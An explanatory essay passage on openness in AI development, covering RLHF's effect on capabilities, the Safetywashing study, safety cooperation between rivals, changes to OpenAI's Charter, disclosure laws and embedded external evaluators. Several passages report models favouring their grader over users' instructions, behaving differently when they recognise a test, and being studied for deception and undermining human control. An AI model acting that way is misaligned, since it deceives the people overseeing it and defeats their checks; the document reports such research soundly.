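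*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. People first wrote good responses to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. People then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to write responses that this second model scored highly. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

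Human judges preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A model needs computing power roughly in proportion to its number of weights, so the smaller model could write a response with less than 1% of the computing power GPT-3 needed. When both models had 175 billion weights, the judges preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points). When GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the task, the figure fell to 71% (±4 points).

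The small model was better than GPT-3 at giving people what they had asked for, though these figures don't mean that it knew more. For a customer, following requests is much of what a language model can do, so the method raised capabilities in a practical sense even though OpenAI had added little knowledge to the model. But the lower figure suggests that other methods could have achieved part of the gain, since a few examples in the prompt cut InstructGPT's lead over an even split from 35 points to 21.

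### Was the work on human feedback a net benefit?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in November 2022. Within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and some people in the AI safety community concluded that research meant to make AI safer had set off a race. Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought human feedback was not yet very important to AI companies' profits, that imitating good responses worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed the method anyway. He also expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities to be small in general, because they were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up.

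Christiano also thought researchers could not study the method's deeper failures until someone had built it. For example, a system might learn to produce work that only looks good to its judges. He doubted that holding back would gain much time, because people would underestimate what AI could do, invest less for a while, and then catch up more abruptly.

A commenter objected that human feedback was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter argued that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, because it started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success less to human feedback than to OpenAI training it to talk directly with ordinary users and making it easy to try, and to the public not having noticed how good language models already were. He expected people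 to find out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

Christiano and the commenter were closer than they had seemed once they compared figures. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2–5%. Christiano accepted that range and guessed that such an increase might bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks. He estimated the total effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The commenter thought money attracted by ChatGPT might speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as other AI investment, which would raise the estimate of one to two weeks to between three and ten weeks. The commenter also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

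Other commenters looked for a fairer comparison than GPT-3 against ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate responses that people rated highly, and had used full reinforcement learning for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. One user had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better from the first day. But OpenAI may also have trained the two davinci models on different data, so nobody could attribute the whole difference to human feedback.

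Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, seemed to support the critic. It became notorious for hostile replies, and the critic called it "economically unviable", relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had not used reinforcement learning. Character.AI was a possible counterexample, because its chatbots impressed people and seemed to depend mostly on prompts and on training with examples of role-play. Outsiders did not know exactly how either company had trained its models.

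Another commenter argued that if others would have developed human feedback anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and if not, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that timing matters and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right about the logic, since a method that brings advanced AI forward by four weeks still helps if it saves more than four weeks of safety work. But he and his critics estimated only how much the research had sped up AI, not how many weeks of safety work it had saved.

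They also argued mostly about developing the method and releasing ChatGPT, rather than about publishing the research. OpenAI could have kept the papers private and still released the chatbot. Publication mattered to the extent that it helped OpenAI's competitors, and the evidence that it did is mixed. The critic claimed that apart from Anthropic, whose founders had largely come from OpenAI, no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own human feedback training before ChatGPT appeared. That is too strong, since DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained this way, in September 2022. But the claim still suggests that a published method may spread slowly until someone shows that it can make money, and that competitors may have learned more from ChatGPT's release than from the papers.

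### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether common safety tests measure anything other than general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score based on twelve tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic. They combined the results using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that best separates the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

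A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| What a higher score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82% |
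| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Gives answers that people or AI judges prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Answers hard science questions, used in research on supervising strong AI | GPQA | 78% |
| Makes similar decisions about different groups of people | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| States the right level of confidence | RMS calibration error | 20% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
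| Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Knows less that could help with biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability. Most of them also rose with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model, report better scores on these tests and present the result as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

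The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right on 70% of the questions where it reports 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the squared calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always reports 95% and is right 90% of the time. The first scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the second scores 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0925. Lower scores are better, so the second model does better despite being overconfident. In the study, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for Brier scores and 20.1% for calibration error alone.

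Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which research is distinct from capabilities. For example, someone could argue equally well that a truthful AI is just an accurate one or that honesty is a separate trait. They recommended that anyone who publishes a safety test report its correlation with capability. They also suggested that researchers spend less time on problems that larger models will probably solve anyway.

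### What the correlations can't settle

These results describe tests, whereas Bostrom's condition applies to techniques. Larger models score higher on TruthfulQA because they know more facts, but someone might still find a way to make a given model more truthful without improving its mathematics. A low correlation also doesn't guarantee that a technique is safe to share. Flattery increased with capability in this study, for example, but teaching a model not to flatter users might also make it better at checking an engineer's plans, which a competitor would value.

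Researchers can measure spillover directly by applying a technique to one model and comparing its capabilities before and after. Ren and colleagues accepted that researchers can control for capability by holding the model constant, but thought the norms for doing so had been weak. Once a safety score becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise it in the easiest way, which is usually to build a more capable model.

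The study's figures also depend on its range of models. The weakest model in its published examples had half a billion weights, and one of the strongest had 70 billion. Over that range, almost anything that depends on knowledge will rise with capability. The leading models of a single year are much closer in ability, so differences in training could matter more among them and the correlations could be weaker. Some of the negative figures also need care, because the WMDP test rates a model as less safe if it has knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A model that knows more about everything will almost inevitably score worse.

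Raw scores may also be the wrong measure for research on supervising strong AI. An experiment can use the hard questions in GPQA to test whether a particular aid helps a non-expert tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The experiment measures how much the non-expert's judgement improves, which can be a lot or a little whatever the model scores by itself. Ren and colleagues answered that, in practice, much of this research had become work on improving scores in mathematics and question answering.

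Correlations can also change with training methods, so Ren and colleagues wanted developers to recalculate them when those methods change. For example, sycophancy got worse with capability among 2024 models, but OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 flattered users less than earlier models.

### What the nuclear locks gave away

Permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, are an older example of a safety technique shared with a rival. The United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains why this was possible, drawing on *Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding about transfers of nuclear safety and security technology. Both countries saw a clear benefit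 in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

A lock wired deep into a warhead's firing circuits would have been harder to share, because Soviet engineers could not have adapted it without learning something about the American circuits or revealing something about their own. More complicated techniques are harder to convey in a document, so the engineers need to work together more, which gives each side more chances to learn things the other did not mean to share.

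Sharing safety research can advance capabilities in two ways. Explaining a technique may reveal secrets about the system it protects, and using it may make that system more capable. Early bomb locks avoided both problems because they could be explained briefly and didn't make the bombs more powerful. Training with human feedback avoided only the first problem. OpenAI could describe the method without revealing much about how it had built GPT-3, but any developer who used it got a better product.

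RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the nuclear example to AI. The United States might again want, for its own sake, to make a competitor safer, but it would have to do so without advancing Chinese capabilities. RAND suggested that discussing procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents might be safer than discussing technical matters. It also noted that a history of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, so a country that avoids all technical exchange now may find it harder to share a technique when it needs to.

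### Which areas rivals could share

Bucknall and 21 colleagues went further than RAND by including technical research. Chinese and American researchers were already collaborating on AI safety. In 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the most common source of foreign co-authors on Americans' AI safety papers, although Americans still wrote a large majority of their papers without them.

The group considered four risks. Joint safety work might advance the most capable AI in the world, or help a rival more than it helps one's own side. It might reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a country's power grid. It might also let a partner do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The group then judged how serious each risk was in four proposed areas of cooperation.

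| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

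Protocols include common definitions of an AI incident and agreed ways to assess a dangerous model. Sharing them carries little risk of advancing capabilities because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Politics is more of a problem, since countries and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

Verification means checking a claim that someone has made, such as how much computing power a training run used. It need not reveal anything else about the system. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries make unarmed observation flights over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. AI verification could still go wrong if inspectors in a data centre learn how its security works, or if one partner builds in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggested developing verification tools in public and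 paying people who find flaws in them.

Evaluations are riskier because testers have to bring out a model's best performance. Researchers found that models solved many problems much better when told to "think step by step". The instruction helped testers, but developers later built it into some of their products. A good test of a dangerous ability can also guide someone trying to create that ability. Tests of weapons knowledge may also require the partners to share weapons secrets.

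Shared infrastructure covers both software for running experiments and large computing centres. A computing centre for safety research can also train dangerous models, though partners who use the same machines have a better chance of noticing. Simple testing software is less worrying, and Britain and Singapore have already made their testing software available to others.

Bucknall and colleagues found protocols and verification easier to cooperate on than evaluations and infrastructure, but did not recommend avoiding any of the four. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and for several of the low ratings they assumed that partners would avoid the sensitive parts of an area. They left the benefits for later research, though the safest area to share may be the least useful. For example, a protocol that records what everyone already knows reveals little, but it can make a rival's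 system safer only if the rival had been ignoring that knowledge.

None of the four areas covers methods for training a model to behave well, which most people probably think of as safety techniques. Bucknall and colleagues cite human feedback as safety research that also improves performance, but they do not rate the risks of cooperating on it. Their results therefore support sharing ways to check and discuss AI systems more than they support Bostrom's broader conclusion about control methods.

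### Checking a result before release

A laboratory can use these cases to examine a safety result before publishing it:

- **Adoption.** Would a developer with no interest in safety use the result anyway? If so, it probably improves the product.
- **Performance.** When the laboratory applies the result to one of its models, does the model do better on general tests, or as well with less computing? The laboratory can express the gain as the extra computing an unchanged model would need to match it.
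- **Explanation.** What would an outsider have to learn about the laboratory's systems, or about other sensitive subjects, in order to use the result?
- **Later uses.** What might others build on the idea in five or ten years? No experiment can answer this, as Soares recognised, so it calls for advice from people who work on capabilities.

The answers depend on when the laboratory runs the checks. By 2022, training with human feedback clearly failed the checks on adoption and performance. In 2017, researchers were using it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and testing it on the models of the day would not have shown how much it would later improve chatbots. When a method fails a check, the laboratory can weigh the spillover into capabilities against the benefit to safety, which may still justify sharing the work.

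Suppose a laboratory invents a way to prove how much computing it used to train a model. The method would not change the model's scores, and a developer with no interest in safety would use it only if customers or governments demanded proof. But if the method relies on the design of a particular chip, explaining it may show outsiders where that chip is vulnerable. The laboratory could avoid this by making the method work with any chip. It could then publish the whole method, so that rivals can look for ways to cheat before anyone depends on it.

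Suppose the laboratory has developed a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The test consists of a set of questions, a way of marking the answers and a new prompting technique that makes models reason better. Any developer would want the prompting technique, and it would raise scores on general tests too. The questions would not make a model more capable in general, but a weapon-maker might learn from them which problems to solve. The laboratory should therefore treat the parts separately. It could publish the marking method and its model's overall result, and give the questions to a government testing body in confidence. It could also hold back the prompting technique, unless other laboratories already use something similar. In that case secrecy would protect very little, and other testers who lacked the technique would underestimate what their own models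 can do.

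## What does openness about goals and governance achieve?

A laboratory that publishes its goals reveals very little about how its systems work, so Bostrom did not add the caveat about spillover that he applied to openness about safety techniques. He expected openness about goals to favour projects whose goals appeal to many people. Researchers, donors and governments can choose which laboratory to help, and most would prefer one that plans to share the benefits of advanced AI over one that plans to keep them.

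He also thought it could build trust. In the terms of the race models, companies that expect to gain from a rival's success have less enmity, and so less reason to skip safety work.

The argument for openness about goals assumes that the goals are attractive and that they differ between laboratories. If a laboratory disclosed that it meant to rule the world, its rivals would have more reason to hurry. If every laboratory promises to benefit humanity, the promise doesn't help a researcher choose between them, and it would be more useful to know who can dismiss the chief executive and who receives the profits.

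### Giving rivals a stake

Bostrom also wanted developers to change their incentives, particularly for the late stages of a race. He suggested that they own shares in one another, set up joint research ventures, pledge to collaborate, and adopt shared principles stating that advanced AI should serve only the common good. In a note, he added that a trusted neutral organisation could monitor each laboratory's progress, help the laboratories coordinate at key points, and perhaps settle disputes.

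Suppose the first of two companies to build advanced AI will earn 100 and the other nothing. If a cross-holding gives each a right to 20% of the other's earnings, the winner keeps 80 and the loser receives 20, so winning is worth 60 more than losing instead of 100 more. With a 50% cross-holding, each company receives 50 whether it wins or loses.

Unlike a pledge, this works even if neither company believes what the other has published. But a share of the profits does not reassure a company that fears what its rival would do with the power. Microsoft, which also develops AI models, owned 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). Microsoft therefore gains if OpenAI succeeds, but the stake gives OpenAI no share in Microsoft's success.

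Competition law may limit closer cooperation. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that AI executives have suggested companies would need the government's consent to slow down together.

### Publishing what a system is for

Krakovna proposed publishing an AI system's objective function but not its optimisation code, which applies openness about goals to the system itself. This works best when people write the objective by hand. Suppose a city uses a program to dispatch ambulances, and the program minimises total waiting time but counts a minute's wait in the suburbs as half a minute. Residents who read the objective can object to this weighting without knowing how the program finds its routes.

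The objective of a modern language model is harder to read. The pretraining objective, predicting the next token, is much the same for every developer and reveals almost nothing about its values. If the developer then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual objective is to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)]

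*x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's response and *r* is the score from the reward model, the second model that learns from people's rankings. *π* is the probability of that response under the model in training, and *π*₀ is its probability under the model before this stage. *β* sets how strongly the developer penalises changes from the earlier model.

A company could publish this formula without revealing anything about what it rewards, because *r* determines that, and *r* depends on the millions or billions of weights in the reward model. Two companies could publish the same formula even if one paid people to prefer accurate answers and the other paid them to prefer flattering ones.

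To disclose the real objective, a company would have to release the reward model, which a rival could use to train a competing system. Krakovna's distinction between the goal and the means of reaching it therefore partly fails, because the reward model is part of both. The company could more safely publish the instructions it gives to the people who rank answers. These would show what the company intended to reward, though the raters might not follow them.

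A trained system may also pursue something other than its developer's stated goals. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, described its earlier work with OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The two organisations had found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what their grader preferred over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. Those stated preferences alone would have become a less reliable guide to the models' behaviour.

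### A promise to stop competing

A company's goals are easier to read than a model's, but stating them takes almost no effort. The statement may be untrue from the start, or the company may change its goals later. OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 is a useful test case because it contained an unusually demanding promise.

In the Charter, OpenAI committed itself to using any influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that would harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It said that its "primary fiduciary duty", its main obligation to put another's interests before its own, was to humanity. Because it was concerned that the last stages of development could become a race without time for adequate precautions, it also committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building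 AGI before it did. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

A leading laboratory that believed this promise could have paused to finish its controls even with a short lead, because OpenAI would have been helping it instead of trying to overtake it.

But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a project qualified for its help. A company that considers itself the most careful will rarely conclude that a rival deserves help. And when several companies are almost level, as the largest were in February 2026, none has clearly come close to AGI before the others. OpenAI had also written in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, which gave it a lasting reason to continue. Outsiders could not have checked its decision without knowing how close each laboratory was to AGI, so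 the promise also depended on openness about capabilities.

Eight years later, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for the company: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

| Subject | Charter, April 2018 | Principles, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Primary fiduciary duty to humanity | The same mission of benefiting all of humanity, but no mention of a fiduciary duty |
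| Power | Avoid uses that unduly concentrate it | Resist its concentration, and make key decisions through democratic processes as well as in laboratories |
| A safer rival close to AGI | Stop competing and assist | No promise to step aside |
| Unsolved safety problems | Do the research needed to make AGI safe and promote its adoption | Also expects periods of working with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further |
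| Changes to the text | No procedure | OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its principles change |

Desmarais (2026) wrote in the Euronews article *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman was less explicit; he left the promise out and did not mention the Charter, which remained on OpenAI's website. That June, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide how it builds AI and approaches public policy. A rival could reasonably guess that the old promise had lapsed, but OpenAI had not announced this.

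The new text is broader in one respect. Altman expected to work with governments and several other developers before "proceeding further", whereas the Charter provided only for helping a single project that was ahead. But he didn't say what would trigger this, even by example, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI should have stopped and had not. If OpenAI no longer meant to assist a rival, dropping the promise was more honest than repeating it. Rivals could benefit from that honesty, though, only if they heard that the promise had been dropped and why.

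OpenAI has also changed its mission statement often. Gioino compared nine of its non-profit's annual tax filings and found six wordings. In the filing for 2018, OpenAI dropped the wish to share its "plans and capabilities" openly. By the filing for 2024, it had also removed the references to safety and to being free of the need for a financial return. OpenAI said that its words and approach had changed to serve the same goal. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the missing safety language, replied that it would now be hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the company accountable for safety.

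Contract terms can disappear too. For years, a clause in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI meant that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) observed that this clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published the principles. Anyone who had relied on it to keep AGI out of one investor's hands had to reconsider.

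### When reputation can enforce a goal

These changes were at least visible, and people could criticise OpenAI for them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked with OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that openness allows reputation to support cooperation. They cited the Charter's promise to assist a rival as a step against a harmful race.

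They treated safety as a collective action problem, in which companies would all be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. Suppose a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*. It should be careful itself if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

where *a* is its payoff if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only the rival is careful, and *d* if neither is. Being careful becomes more attractive when *p*, *a* or *b* rises, and when *c* or *d* falls. Reputation works mainly by lowering *c*, the reward for cheating a careful rival, and people who see companies keep their word also have reason to raise *p*.

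With invented payoffs of *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 12 and *d* = 4, a company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. Now suppose that a company caught cheating a careful rival loses 6 because staff, customers and partners leave.

| Chance that outsiders catch the breach | Expected payoff from cheating a careful rival | Confidence in the rival needed to stay careful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | No level is enough |
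| 25% | 10.5 | No level is enough |
| 50% | 9 | More than 80% |
| 75% | 7.5 | More than 62% |
| 100% | 6 | More than 50% |

In this example, even complete trust in the rival is enough only if outsiders catch more than a third of breaches. A company therefore has to be open about what it does as well as what it intends. Askell and colleagues suggested explaining decisions about releases, letting visitors into the laboratory, and opening some systems to detailed scrutiny, for example by paying people who find faults. They did not want full transparency, which they considered not always necessary or sufficient for accountability. They preferred companies to open up gradually, each responding to the other, so that neither risks much at any step.

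People also need to be able to recognise a breach. Askell and colleagues conceded that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, and that vague terms may leave no clear line between keeping and breaking it. The Charter's promise had this weakness, since nobody could have said exactly when OpenAI was obliged to stop competing.

Reputational pressure may need to be backed by someone with the power to punish. Askell and colleagues compared two self-regulating industries. American nuclear power companies inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which observers generally consider more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. A possible reason is that a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose meaningful sanctions.

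OpenAI accepted a governance condition of this kind in October 2025, when it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that left its non-profit in control of the business. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, the non-profit had a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Anyone could check that OpenAI had kept this promise, but nine of the non-profit's eleven directors still sat on both boards, so keeping it had done little to separate the two bodies.

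Concern for reputation also restrains a company less if the race has an end. A company that expects to deal with the same customers, staff and rivals for decades has much to lose by cheating, but one that expects AGI to give it lasting power over them may not need their goodwill afterwards. Askell and colleagues thought that a race to stay ahead might continue indefinitely and called the case for a definitive endpoint speculative. If they were wrong, a good record in the early years would be poor evidence of how a company will behave at the end.

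### What outsiders can check in 2026

By 2026, developers were publishing documents more specific than charters. In its Model Spec, OpenAI describes how its models should behave and whose instructions should take priority when they conflict. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models. Both companies are answering Krakovna's question about what a system is for, in words rather than code. Outsiders can check whether a released model follows its document by giving it difficult requests and comparing its replies with the text. But Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Outsiders also cannot try the models that a company uses only internally.

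Safety frameworks describe which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what safeguards it will require before going further. They can also reveal part of the company's strategy to rivals. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival that read this would know that releasing such a system could lead OpenAI to relax its requirements.

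A framework is harder to check than a behaviour document because much of it concerns work inside the company. Since GPT-4, outside teams have tested early versions of OpenAI's models before release, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, they examined scheming, hacking and planning laboratory experiments, among other abilities. These teams can dispute a company's test results, but they cannot tell from testing a model whether managers followed the framework when they decided to release it.

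California has given such documents some legal force. Under SB 53, in effect since January 2026, companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must also publish a report with each new model, notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and respect protections for whistleblowers. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

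A company that ignores its published framework therefore risks a fine as well as embarrassment. But the company still writes the framework itself, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a large company might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to delay a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the law covers developers above the same revenue threshold. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation could cost them up to $1 million.

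| Document or law | What anyone can check | What requires inside access or legal powers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour documents | Whether a released model follows the text when they test it | Whether the company trained the model on the text, and how unreleased models behave |
| Safety frameworks | The stated limits, and any changes between versions | Whether the company tested thoroughly and kept to the limits |
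| SB 53 | Whether the framework and model reports exist, and the reasons given for changes | Incident reports, risk assessments of internal use, and passages the company has redacted |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Whether the framework exists | Incident reports, and whether the company complies |

### Letting evaluators inside

Most of what matters in the last column happens inside the companies. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access (reported by Oreskovic). Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

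In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo planned to send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

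The assessors had less access than an employee would. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff had to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company had not already approved. OpenAI answered that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

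Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but judged that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies made in September, without mentioning the pledge. Critics could compare the programme with the pledge within days because the pledge and the programme's terms were both public. Nobody yet knows whether their criticism will put enough pressure on OpenAI to change the terms.

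For reputation to work, the assessors' findings also have to reach the public. Under the terms Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

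On 30 November, Altman and Brockman returned to the problem the Charter had tried to solve. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed that all leading laboratories accept limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. The Charter had asked OpenAI to give way to a safer rival, but this plan would bind every company at once, so a careful one would not have to fall behind. They added that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage. A pause that hurts a company competitively is better evidence of its goals than a statement, if outsiders can confirm the pause.

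But they did not say who would check that laboratories kept to the limits, or what would happen to one that did not, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Bostrom had suggested a neutral monitor for that job. The four organisations at OpenAI could do part of it, but OpenAI chose them, and their pilots cover only one company. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed under the Accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. If those auditors apply the same standards and publish enough of what they find, each company will have better evidence than its rivals' statements when deciding whether it can risk slowing down.
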